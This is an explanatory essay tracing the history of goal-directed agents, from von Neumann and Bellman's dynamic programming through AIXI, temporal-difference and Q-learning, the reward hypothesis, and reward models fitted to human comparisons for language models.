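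Von Neumann and Morgenstern concluded that a three-player game is fundamentally different from a two-player one. They hoped that games with very large numbers of players might be simpler again, as a gas of 10^25 particles is easier to treat than a solar system. But they warned that big coalitions could turn a large market back into a game with few players. Their solution was a set of possible divisions of the payoff, which they called stable, rather than a single best division. Von Neumann conjectured that every game had such a set, but William Lucas published a counterexample in 1968.

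Shubik, Nash, McCarthy and two others invented a game called "so long, sucker", in which a player must form a coalition and at some point betray a partner to win. When Nash double-crossed him, McCarthy used his few remaining moves to punish Nash. Nash protested that a little calculation would have shown McCarthy that the betrayal was in Nash's interest. If McCarthy cared only about winning, his revenge was irrational. If he also cared about not being cheated, the rules of the game didn't describe his utilities, and Nash had done the wrong calculation.

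### Language models that train against themselves

Researchers have recently tried self-play on language models, partly because it needs no examples written by people. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu, Yue and colleagues (2025) had a single model take two roles. As proposer, it writes small programming puzzles, such as predicting what a piece of code will output, and as solver, it tries to answer them. A computer runs the code to check the answers.

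If this were a zero-sum game, the proposer would do best to set impossible puzzles, from which the solver would learn nothing. To prevent this, the proposer gets no reward when the solver always fails. Otherwise its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, which is 0.875 when the solver succeeds one time in eight and 0.125 when it succeeds seven times in eight. This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model by 15.2 points on mathematics tests and 5.0 points on coding tests.

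Liu, Guertler, Yu and colleagues (2025) used only zero-sum games in *SPIRAL*, including Kuhn's three-card poker. A single model plays both seats, writing out its reasoning before each move, and training rewards the winning side. The first seat in Kuhn's game loses slightly even with perfect play, so they measured each result against the average for that seat. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on this game improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests. It did better than the same model trained to imitate 25,000 expert games.

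It is surprising that training on three-card poker improved a model's mathematics. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model picked up habits that carry over, such as working through cases and calculating expected values. Some of the gains in *SPIRAL* and *Absolute Zero* may also come from skills that the models already had and that almost any further training would have brought out. The main results in both papers come from Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen mathematics model rewards at random, and its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by about 21 points, while models from other families gained little or nothing.

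## Goals pursued over many steps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern analysed games of many moves, such as chess and poker, as if each player made a single decision. Before the first move, the player chooses a strategy, which is a complete plan for every position that could arise. This approach helps with proving theorems but not with finding a good plan. A shopkeeper who orders 0, 1 or 2 crates every week for 20 weeks has 3^20 possible sequences of orders, about 3.5 billion, and many more plans if she may adjust her orders to her sales.

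Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, objected that this approach requires too much information. Dana needs only a policy that gives this week's order from her current stock and the number of weeks left, so she doesn't need to know in advance what she will order in week 12.

To find the best policy, Bellman used what he called the principle of optimality. In an optimal policy, whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state that results. Dana can therefore work backwards. She first finds the best order in week 20 for each possible stock level. She then knows what each stock level is worth at the end of week 19, so she can find the best orders for week 19, and so on back to week 1. With 10 stock levels, she evaluates 20 × 10 × 3 = 600 orders instead of 3.5 billion sequences.

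The method takes a lot of computation when the state has many parts. If Dana sells six products with 10 stock levels each, she has a million states to consider. Bellman later named this problem the curse of dimensionality.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states, such as Dana's stock levels
- a set of actions
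- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s
- γ, the discount, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If customers who find an empty shelf stay away the following week, Dana's present stock is no longer enough to predict her sales. She can restore the assumption by including in the state whether the shelf was empty last week.

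Let V(s) be the largest expected total of discounted rewards that an agent can get from state s. Bellman's equation is

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward for the action. V(s′) is the value of the next state if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. The sum averages this value over the possible next states, and γ reduces it because it comes a step later. The maximum picks the action with the highest total. An agent that knows V can therefore act well over the whole future by looking only one step ahead.

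Abel and colleagues note that with finite numbers of states and actions, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. Unlike the card players of game theory, this agent gains nothing by choosing at random, because it has no opponent to outguess.

### Waiting or investing

Suppose an agent can wait, which pays 1 and leaves it where it is, or invest, which pays 0 now and 2 on every later step. With a discount of 0.9, waiting forever is worth

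1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

and investing at once is worth

0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = (0.9 × 2)/(1 − 0.9) = 18.

With a discount factor γ of 0.4, waiting is worth 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and investing is worth 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. In general, the values are 1/(1 − γ) for waiting and 2γ/(1 − γ) for investing, so waiting is better when γ is below 0.5 and investing is better when it is above 0.5. The better choice depends on γ even though the rewards stay the same, so a list of rewards does not fully specify a goal.

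Bellman's equation also covers delayed plans, such as waiting once and then investing. With a discount factor of 0.9, that plan is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, less than the 18 from investing immediately, so the agent should invest immediately.

In larger problems nobody can solve the equation by inspection, so Bellman recommended successive approximation. One can guess that every state is worth 0, put that guess into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeat with the result. Each round accounts for one more future step. In this example, waiting looks better in the first two rounds (1 to 0, then 1.9 to 1.8), but investing wins in the third, 3.42 to 2.71. Bellman preferred to start from the value of an actual policy, such as always waiting, because the estimates then never fall from one round to the next.

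A discount can represent impatience, interest, or the probability that there will be a next step, as in Bellman's gold-mining problem. A machine has a 50% chance of extracting 60 kilograms from a mine called Anaconda and a 90% chance of extracting 25 kilograms from another called Bonanza. If it fails, it breaks for good. Anaconda yields more on average, 30 kilograms against 22.5. But trying each mine once yields an average of 30 + 0.5 × 22.5 = 41.25 kilograms if the machine starts with Anaconda, and 22.5 + 0.9 × 30 = 49.5 if it starts with Bonanza. The machine should go first to the mine with the higher ratio of expected gain to expected loss. Bellman warned that this simple rule fails in more complicated problems.

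### What Bellman and Shapley acknowledged

Bellman's gold-mining equation had a military origin. His autobiography, excerpted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, traces it to "multi-strike analysis". Bellman was then at the RAND Corporation in California, which worked for the US Air Force. Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, places his first work on dynamic programming in the planning of nuclear war, including how to allocate scarce atomic bombs.

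Bellman said he became interested in multistage decisions in the summer of 1949, when Ed Paxson, a RAND colleague, suggested the topic. He said he chose the name "dynamic programming" in 1950 to hide mathematical research from Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research". The story can't be quite right, because Wilson took office in 1953 and Bellman had already used the name in a paper published in 1952.

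Others had already solved particular problems this way, and Bellman contributed a general method. *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?* (2018) lists Pierre Massé's work on reservoirs (1944), Abraham Wald's on when to stop collecting data (1947), and a 1951 study of inventories by Kenneth Arrow and two co-authors. Massé, a French engineer, had to decide each month how much water to release from hydroelectric reservoirs in wartime, when coal was very scarce. His rule, as Klein describes it, was to keep releasing water as long as using it now was worth more than he expected it to be worth later.

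Lloyd Shapley, at Princeton, extended the minimax theorem to many steps. In the stochastic games of Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, two players with opposed interests choose at the same time. Their choices determine both the payment and the chances of moving to each possible next state, and every round carries some chance that play will stop. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game. The equation for the value of a state is

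v(s) = val [ payment + Σ P(s′ | s, i, j) v(s′) ]

where i and j are the players' choices and val is von Neumann's minimax value. Rosa and Carl's card game was worth 1/7 to Rosa. If they repeat it, with a 90% chance of another round each time, its value satisfies v = 1/7 + 0.9v, so v = 10/7. With several states, a player may accept a loss now to reach a better position.

If one player has no real choice, val becomes an ordinary maximum. The game then reduces to a Markov decision process, as *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* points out. Shapley's equation therefore includes Bellman's as a special case, in which the discount factor is the chance of another round.

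Shapley's equation requires a minimax value at every step, which shows his debt to von Neumann. Lecture slides on his paper *Stochastic Games* reproduce his citation of a 1937 article by von Neumann.

Von Neumann's influence on Bellman is harder to establish. Bellman's 1954 survey has 50 references, none to von Neumann. Its last example is a zero-sum game in which each player tries to ruin the other, but there he cited Shapley. To deal with chance, Bellman wrote that we "must agree to measure the value of a policy" by an average. He presented expected return as a convention and did not mention the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern had offered for it.

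Bellman's *The Theory of Games* (1957) does credit von Neumann, alongside Borel, with the foundations of game theory. Bellman dedicated his main book, *Dynamic Programming* (1957), to Betty-Jo, "whose decision processes defy analysis". But *Applied Dynamic Programming* (Bellman and Dreyfus, 1962) is dedicated "To the Memory of John von Neumann, Inspiration and Friend".

The dedication is good evidence of personal influence, and Bellman had opportunities for it at Los Alamos during the war and as a doctoral student at Princeton. But it doesn't mention any particular idea. The 1944 book already contained an argument that worked backwards from the end of a chess game, so Bellman could have learned that step there. But Massé had used a similar step without the book, and Bellman credited Paxson in his own account of the origin.

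### A maximiser that behaves like a thermostat

Bellman developed his method for decisions under chance and was slow to apply it to the controllers that interested Wiener. He later wrote that he should have seen the connection several years earlier. He eventually noticed that the solution to a control problem is a policy, a rule that gives the action to take for each state of the system and amount of time left. He described policy as the mathematical form of the engineer's "feedback control". By 1959, Bellman and Kalaba, in *Dynamic Programming and Feedback Control*, were treating feedback control as a multistage decision process from the start.

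A small example shows the connection exactly. Let x(t) be an error and u(t) a correction, so that

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

and let the cost of each step be x² + u². The first term penalises error and the second penalises effort. The goal is to minimise the total cost over an unlimited number of steps, without discounting, which is the same as maximising minus the cost.

Doubling the starting error and every correction multiplies the total cost by four, and reversing all the signs leaves it unchanged. The lowest possible cost from x must therefore be Px² for some number P. Bellman's equation, with a minimum in place of the maximum, becomes

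Px² = min over u of [ x² + u² + P(x + u)² ]

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to u is zero:

2u + 2P(x + u) = 0, so u = −(P/(1 + P))x

Putting this back into the equation and dividing by x² gives

P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² − P − 1 = 0

The positive solution is P = (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618. Since 1.618/2.618 = 0.618, the best action is

u = −0.618x

This is the negative feedback of the earlier controllers, with a gain of 0.618. In those examples somebody had to choose the gain, but here the cost determines it. Starting from an error of 10, the totals are:

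| Gain | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 288.9 |
| 0.5 | 166.7 |
| 0.618 | 161.8 |
| 1.0 | 200.0 |
| 1.5 | 433.3 |

A designer could write down the same corrections in advance as −6.18, −2.36, −0.90 and so on. In an undisturbed system, this list works as well as the rule. But if a gust of wind adds 5 to the error after the first step, the list leaves the system permanently 5 away from its target, while the rule corrects the extra error.

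The equation for P is a simple case of the Riccati equation, which plays the same role in systems with many variables. Bellman noticed its importance but published little about it, because he was saving it for a student's doctoral thesis. The student decided not to pursue it, and meanwhile Rudolf Kalman and others published their own results.

So an agent with a number to maximise can behave exactly like one with a target to hold, and watching them correct errors would not reveal which is which. But this depends on the shape of the reward function. Suppose the agent keeps the same system but receives x − u² at each step, with a discount of 0.9. Raising u by one unit raises x by one unit at every later step, which adds 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 to the discounted total. The penalty u² grows at a rate of 2u, so the agent should raise u until 2u = 9. The best action is therefore u = 4.5 at every step,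 whatever x is, so the agent ignores its measurements and pushes x upward indefinitely.

An agent's best policy also depends on which actions are available. If the agent with the cost x² + u² could also put effort into a shield against the wind, its best policy might start with the shield, much as the heating controller's best policy included a backup generator.

### From one environment to all of them

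A Markov decision process assumes that the agent can see the state, but a robot's camera or a doctor's test usually reveals only part of it. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes the usual extension, in which the agent receives an observation that depends on a hidden state. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, called its belief, and updates it after every action and observation. Its policy can then depend on everything it has seen and done.

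Russell and Norvig's textbook put a very general version of this at the centre of AI in 1995. Their rational agent takes the action with the highest expected score on a performance measure, given its observations so far and any built-in knowledge. (Russell later criticised this design because people cannot state their objectives completely.) A rational choice can still turn out badly. Suppose the agent in the earlier example cannot undo its investment, and gives it a 70% chance of paying 2 per step and a 30% chance of paying nothing. Investing is then worth 0.7 × 18 = 12.6 on average, which is more than 10, so it is the rational choice even if the agent is unlucky and gets nothing.

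The textbook definition leaves the agent's built-in knowledge open. Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal rather than a program, starts with none beyond a preference for simple explanations. In the notation of his agent model, where y_k is an action and x_k an input containing a reward r_k, AIXI's action in cycle k is

y_k = arg max over y_k of Σ over x_k … max over y_m of Σ over x_m (r_k + … + r_m) × W

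Here m is the last cycle, and W is the weight of a complete history of actions and inputs:

W = Σ 2^(−length of q), over every program q that would produce these inputs in response to these actions

It is easiest to start from W:

1. AIXI considers every computer program that could be its environment, and drops those that conflict with what it has observed.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. If only two programs fit, of 10 and 12 bits, the shorter one gets 80% of the weight.
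3. For each possible future, it multiplies the total reward by the weight of the programs that would produce that future.
4. It works backwards from cycle m, summing over possible inputs and choosing the best action at each stage, as Dana did with her orders.
5. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result, and repeats the calculation.

No computer can carry this out. To find all the programs that fit, AIXI would have to determine which of them ever produce an output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide questions of this kind. Hutter also described a version limited to programs of length l that run for at most t steps per cycle. Its computing time grows roughly as t × 2^l, so with programs of only 100 bits it would need about 10^30 × t steps for each action.

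Legg and Hutter turned the same ideas into a measure of intelligence, which they defined informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ over μ of 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where μ runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that the policy earns in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ.

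Requiring success in a wide range of environments excludes systems that succeed in only one. Levine's example is a thermostat with its output wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that when the room gets cold, it makes the room colder. To succeed after such changes, an agent would need to keep track of what its switches do. Levine cites a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes this precise. If an agent chooses nearly as well as possible under every local change to its environment, one can recover an approximately correct causal model of that environment from its choices. The theorem applies to decisions that don't alter the environment and assumes the agent is told of each change.

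One difficulty with the Legg–Hutter score is that simple environments dominate it. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler one and nothing in the other scores about 0.11. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simpler one and 0.8 in the other scores about 0.09, although many people would call it more capable.

A more serious objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and the definition does not specify which language to use. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that, with some languages, AIXI gives so much weight to environments that punish any departure from a fixed policy that it follows that policy as long as it keeps earning some reward. It therefore never gets the evidence that would correct this weighting. A suitable language can also give a simple program an almost perfect intelligence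 score. These languages are arguably contrived, but there is no agreed test for a natural one.

The definition also places the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by actions and inputs, whereas a real program runs on a computer that its own actions could damage. AIXI considers only computable environments, and since AIXI is not computable, none of them can contain AIXI itself. For the same reason, it cannot correctly model a second AIXI. The most general agent in this tradition therefore cannot exactly represent an opponent as capable as itself, which is the case von Neumann cared about most.

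Representing every goal by a single number also requires complete preferences, meaning that any two outcomes can be ranked or judged equal. Aumann questioned this assumption. Abel and colleagues give happiness and justice as examples of values that may not be comparable. A designer who encodes both in one reward has to decide how much of one makes up for a loss of the other.

Levine's main complaint is that the classical agent assumes unlimited computation. The Legg–Hutter score likewise ignores computing time, so a program that needs a century for each move scores the same as one that needs a second. Legg and Hutter can fairly answer that they were defining intelligence, not designing a machine. Practical agents cannot average over all programs. Many use no model of their environment and instead estimate the values in Bellman's equation from experience.

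## Learning to reach a goal from reward

An agent that has no model of its environment can learn by trying actions and repeating the ones that turn out well. Psychologists described this kind of learning in animals before anyone built it into a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Of Mice, Men, and Machines* (2024) traces it to Edward Thorndike, who experimented on cats in the 1890s. He concluded that an animal tends to repeat responses that soon bring satisfaction and drop those that bring discomfort.

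Alan Turing proposed to train machines this way in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*. What he called a P-type machine starts with an incomplete table of instructions:

1. When the machine reaches a situation that the table doesn't cover, it picks an action at random and enters it provisionally.
2. A "pleasure" signal from the teacher makes all the provisional entries permanent.
3. A "pain" signal erases them all.

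If the machine has made two good choices and one bad one when the teacher signals pain, it loses all three entries, because the signal doesn't indicate which choice was bad. The teacher could signal after every choice, but would then have to know the right answer each time. Turing worked through the training on paper. In one case he continued until the machine's organisation resembled that of the ACE, the computer he had designed for the National Physical Laboratory.

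In the summer of 1951, Marvin Minsky, a graduate student at Princeton, and Dean Edmonds, a physics student, built a machine that dealt with part of this problem. They assembled SNARC (Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator) at Harvard from about 300 vacuum tubes and part of a bomber's autopilot. It had about 40 artificial neurons, and a knob on each set the probability that a signal would get through. When one did, a capacitor briefly stored a record of it. If the operator pressed the reward button during that time, a motor turned the knob so that a signal was more likely to get through in future. According to The Scientist, a magnetic clutch restricted this change to neurons that had fired recently.

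SNARC simulated a rat in a maze and showed its position with lights. The rat moved at random at first, then increasingly along paths that had led to reward. If it made a crucial turn too long before the reward, the capacitor had already lost its record of the turn, so the turn got no credit. Deciding which earlier choices deserve credit for a result is a general difficulty, which Minsky named the credit-assignment problem in 1961. He also admitted that SNARC could never form a plan.

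### Minsky and von Neumann

Minsky's doctoral thesis, finished in 1954, was also about neural networks, and his department wasn't sure that it was mathematics. In Web of Stories' *A golden opportunity for young scientists after World War II*, recorded in 2011, he recalled that the department sent a draft to von Neumann, who answered that if it wasn't mathematics yet, it soon would be. In an interview thirty years earlier, Minsky had said that the chairman, Albert Tucker, went to von Neumann, who told him that it would be mathematics someday and that they should encourage it. In both accounts, Minsky was repeating what the head of department had told him.

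According to Winston's *Marvin Minsky*, a profile for the Turing Award, von Neumann was on Minsky's thesis committee, and von Neumann, Wiener and Shannon supported Minsky for a fellowship at Harvard. Winston had been Minsky's student, so his account may not be independent of Minsky's. Still, the story is plausible, and it shows von Neumann helping a young researcher who worked on learning machines.

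It doesn't show that he gave Minsky the idea. SNARC was already running in 1951, and Minsky named its sources as McCulloch and Pitts's formal neurons and the psychologist B. F. Skinner's methods of training animals with rewards.

SNARC's influence on later learning systems is also doubtful. Minsky (2011) says in *My PhD thesis on learning machines* that his thesis included networks that try to predict what will come next in a stream of data, which is close to the methods that later succeeded. But he never published it, and he thought nobody had followed up its ideas. In Web of Stories' *The end of my PhD on learning machines*, he described turning in the mid-1950s to symbolic reasoning, which starts from the highest functions of thought and works down.

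### Klopf's goal-seeking neurons

A. Harry Klopf, a researcher for the US Air Force, revived the subject in a 1972 report and a 1982 book, *The Hedonistic Neuron*. He thought theorists of the brain had taken the wrong kind of goal from cybernetics. Ashby's homeostat worked towards a steady state, much as the body holds its temperature near 37 degrees. Klopf argued that living systems fundamentally seek a maximum, a tendency he called heterostasis, and that steady states are only a means to it. In the terms used earlier, he replaced target goals with maximised ones.

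More unusually, he held that single neurons have this goal. A neuron receives excitatory signals, which push it toward firing, and inhibitory signals, which hold it back. Klopf treated excitation as the neuron's pleasure and inhibition as its pain. His learning rule works roughly like this:

1. A neuron fires, and the connections that were active at that moment become eligible for change for a short time.
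2. If further excitation arrives in that time, the neuron strengthens the excitatory connections that helped it fire.
3. If inhibition arrives instead, the neuron strengthens the inhibitory connections that were active.

On this theory, a brain seeks goals because its parts do. The period of eligibility does the same job as SNARC's capacitor.

In the late 1970s, the Air Force funded a project at the University of Massachusetts to examine Klopf's theory. Andrew Barto worked on it, and Richard Sutton, who had corresponded with Klopf as an undergraduate, joined him as a student. In the preface to their textbook, they recall separating Klopf's ideas and finding that computing researchers had largely neglected the simplest one, a learning system that wants something and changes its behaviour to get more of a special signal from its environment. They dedicated the book to Klopf's memory.

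This influence is much better documented than most in this history, because Barto and Sutton named both the idea and the man it came from. It also makes it harder to trace the modern use of reward back to von Neumann. He had given agents a number to maximise, but Barto and Sutton came to the subject through a theory about neurons.

Barto and Sutton kept the ideas of maximising and eligibility but assigned the goal to the whole agent instead of the neuron. In 1983, with Charles Anderson, they published a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, which NSF's *Reinforcement Learning* describes as an early demonstration. The program could push the cart left or right, and its only outside feedback was a penalty when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track. One part of the program chose the pushes, and another learned to predict the penalty. If a push made failure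 look less likely, the program could count that as a success without waiting for the pole to fall.

### Temporal-difference learning

Sutton developed the predicting part into a general method, temporal-difference learning, which he set out in 1988. It estimates a value function, the expected sum of future rewards from each state under the agent's policy. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, the agent makes this change:

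V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The bracket contains the prediction error, which is the difference between the old estimate, V(s), and a newer one based on the reward just received and the value of the next state. The discount is γ, as in Bellman's equation, and the step size α determines how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

Suppose a backgammon program gives a position a value of 0.5, meaning that it expects to win half the time. A move later, it reaches a position with a value of 0.9. The reward is 0 because the game isn't over, the discount is 1 and the step size is 0.1. The new value of the first position is

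0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 1 × 0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.54

The program adjusts its earlier estimate to match the later one more closely before the game ends, even though it may still lose. Like Samuel's checkers program, it treats the later estimate as the better one. Sutton's method uses actual rewards to keep the estimates sensible, whereas Samuel relied on a fixed score for pieces.

The update is also a negative feedback loop, with a gain of 0.1. If the next value stayed at 0.9, the error would shrink from 0.4 to 0.36, then to 0.324, and continue toward zero. So an agent with a maximised goal can contain a mechanism with a target goal. The target here moves, because 0.9 is an estimate that the agent will revise.

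Information about a reward travels backwards to earlier states. For example, an agent passes through states A, B and C in turn and then receives a reward of 1. All values start at zero, the discount is 1 and the step size is 0.5.

| After trip | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 |

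The reward takes three trips to affect A. Sutton's full method speeds this up with eligibility traces, which descend from Klopf's rule and pass each error back to recently visited states. If the trace halves at each step, the first trip raises C to 0.5, B to 0.25 and A to 0.125.

NSF also reports that researchers in the 1990s found the same principle in the brain. Wolfram Schultz had recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that they fired when the animal got unexpected juice. Once a light regularly came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead, and if no juice followed, their activity dropped below normal. This pattern matches a prediction error, which is positive when the juice is unexpected, zero when it arrives as expected, and negative when it is missing. The finding supports Sutton's rule better than it supports Klopf's theory, because a fairly small group of neurons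 seems to send the error to large parts of the brain, whereas Klopf proposed that each neuron pursues its own pleasure.

### Q-learning

A value function tells an agent how good each state is, but to choose an action the agent must also know which state the action leads to. Christopher Watkins removed this requirement in his 1989 Cambridge thesis by giving values to actions. Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The update is

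Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The agent never uses the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) from the Markov decision process. It samples them by acting.

Consider again the agent that can wait, which pays 1 each time, or invest, which pays 0 now and 2 on every later step. With a discount of 0.9, investing is worth 18. Suppose the agent's present estimate for investing is 10, and its estimate for the state after investing is 15. If it invests with a step size of 0.1, the estimate becomes

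10 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 15 − 10) = 10.35

Repeated trials bring the estimate to 18.

The agent has to make those trials. If all its estimates start at zero and it waits first, the estimate for waiting rises to 0.1. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will then wait forever and collect a total worth 10 instead of 18. To avoid this, designers make the agent act at random some of the time. The agent can still learn the best policy, because the update uses the next action with the highest estimate, not the one the agent takes.

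Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step size suitably. The proof requires a table with a separate entry for each pair of state and action. The guarantee no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table, but in the 2010s DeepMind used such networks to train agents that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the pixels on the screen.

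### The reward hypothesis

Q-learning tries to maximise whatever reward its designer supplies. Sutton's long-held reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is well described as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives as reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) combine this hypothesis with McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would also solve AI.

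*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical survey, observes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that even specialists use "goal" both for maximising total reward and for accomplishments such as picking up a spoon or getting to the refrigerator.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied mathematically which tasks a reward can express. They imagined a designer who has a task in mind and a learning agent that maximises whatever reward the designer gives it. The designer can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. The reward must be Markov, meaning it can depend on the present step but not on the earlier history. For each kind of description,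 they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

The idea behind one of their counterexamples can be shown with simple addition. Suppose Bob is a robot that walks back and forth between two doors and shows a red or a blue light at each. Alice wants a different colour at each door but doesn't care which door gets which. She can set four rewards, one for each colour at each door. Together, the two good policies, red–blue and blue–red, earn each of the four rewards once. So do the two bad policies, red–red and blue–blue. The two pairs therefore have the same total reward, so the good policies can't both score higher than both bad ones.

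Some tasks become possible if Alice is less demanding. If only blue–blue is unacceptable, she can rank it last by rewarding red more than blue. But she can't make the other three policies equally good without making blue–blue just as good. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

The other type of counterexample involves places that Bob never visits. Alice might want him to show red in a room his policy never leads him to enter. No reward can distinguish a policy that would show red there from an otherwise identical one that would show blue, because neither policy ever collects a reward in that room.

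### A fifth axiom about time

Bowling and colleagues defined goals as preferences among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. In the example of the unvisited room, the two policies produce exactly the same history, so this definition gives Alice no reason to prefer either one. That seems fair, because any emergency that might really happen has some chance of appearing in a history.

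If Alice's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility. She can then define the reward for each step as the increase in utility that the step brings, and the hypothesis is trivially true. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues needed a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single event, and let A and B be two histories that could follow it. Then

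u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [ u(A) − u(B) ]

where the factor γ(t) is between 0 and 1, and may depend on t but not on A or B. Suppose A is a dinner and B a sandwich, A is better by 6 units, and t is a bus ride with a factor of 0.9. A bus ride followed by the dinner must then be better than a bus ride followed by the sandwich by 5.4. The event that comes first may make everything after it matter less, but it must not change the order.

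Alice's task with the doors breaks this rule. She prefers blue after red and red after blue, so changing the first colour reverses her preference about the second. She can fix this by adding the last colour Bob showed to the state. The reward for each colour can then depend on whether it differs from the previous one.

Under their interpretation of the hypothesis, Bowling and colleagues proved that the five axioms hold if and only if a reward r and a discount γ exist such that

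u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h. This has the same shape as Bellman's equation, but the discount doesn't have to be constant. It can be 1 throughout, or drop to 0 where one game ends and the next begins.

### What a single number leaves out

*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, argued that maximising reward could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. It also said that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputed this and argued against treating problems with several objectives as special cases.

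Limits are the clearest difficulty. Suppose an autonomous taxi should earn as much as possible, provided that its average arrival is no later than promised. It has three possible routines:

| Routine | Earnings | Average arrival |
|---|---|---|
| A | £60 | on time |
| B | £100 | 10 minutes late |
| C | £20 | 10 minutes early |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. Each is then mixed half and half with C. On average, A with C earns £40 and arrives 5 minutes early, while B with C earns £60 and arrives on time, so the company prefers B with C. This reverses its preference between A and B, which the independence axiom forbids. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with an abstract example and show that such limits can also violate continuity.

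Attitudes to risk can conflict with the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it cares enough about a steady total, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. To do that, it must remember the first number. As with the doors, adding the number to the state solves the problem.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies both kinds of task and a third kind, modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might be told never to enter a place from which it couldn't return to its charger.

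In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues accept the theorem but warn that anyone who writes down a reward also accepts the theorem's axioms, including completeness and independence. They recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals. They also want the field to pay more attention to agents that keep adapting and never finish a task, an approach they connect with Wiener's cybernetics.

Completeness seems the most serious restriction, because adding memory to the state doesn't help with it. Even when a suitable reward exists, the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it if Alice can't state her preferences.

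### Rewards from human comparisons

The 2021 paper on Markov rewards quotes Michael Littman and colleagues on how hard it is to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". It would be harder still to write a formula for a helpful reply to someone whose father is ill. People can, however, usually say which of two replies they prefer. Developers of language models use such judgements in this way:

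1. They train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing.
2. They train it further to imitate good answers that people have written.
3. The model produces several answers to each of many requests, and people compare them.
4. The developers fit a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score that agrees with the comparisons as far as possible.
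5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

Step 4 usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives 73%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. The developers adjust the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

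The formula assumes that people's choices are consistent with a single score for each option. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, so about 88% should prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of scores can reproduce all three results, and the reward model can only approximate them.

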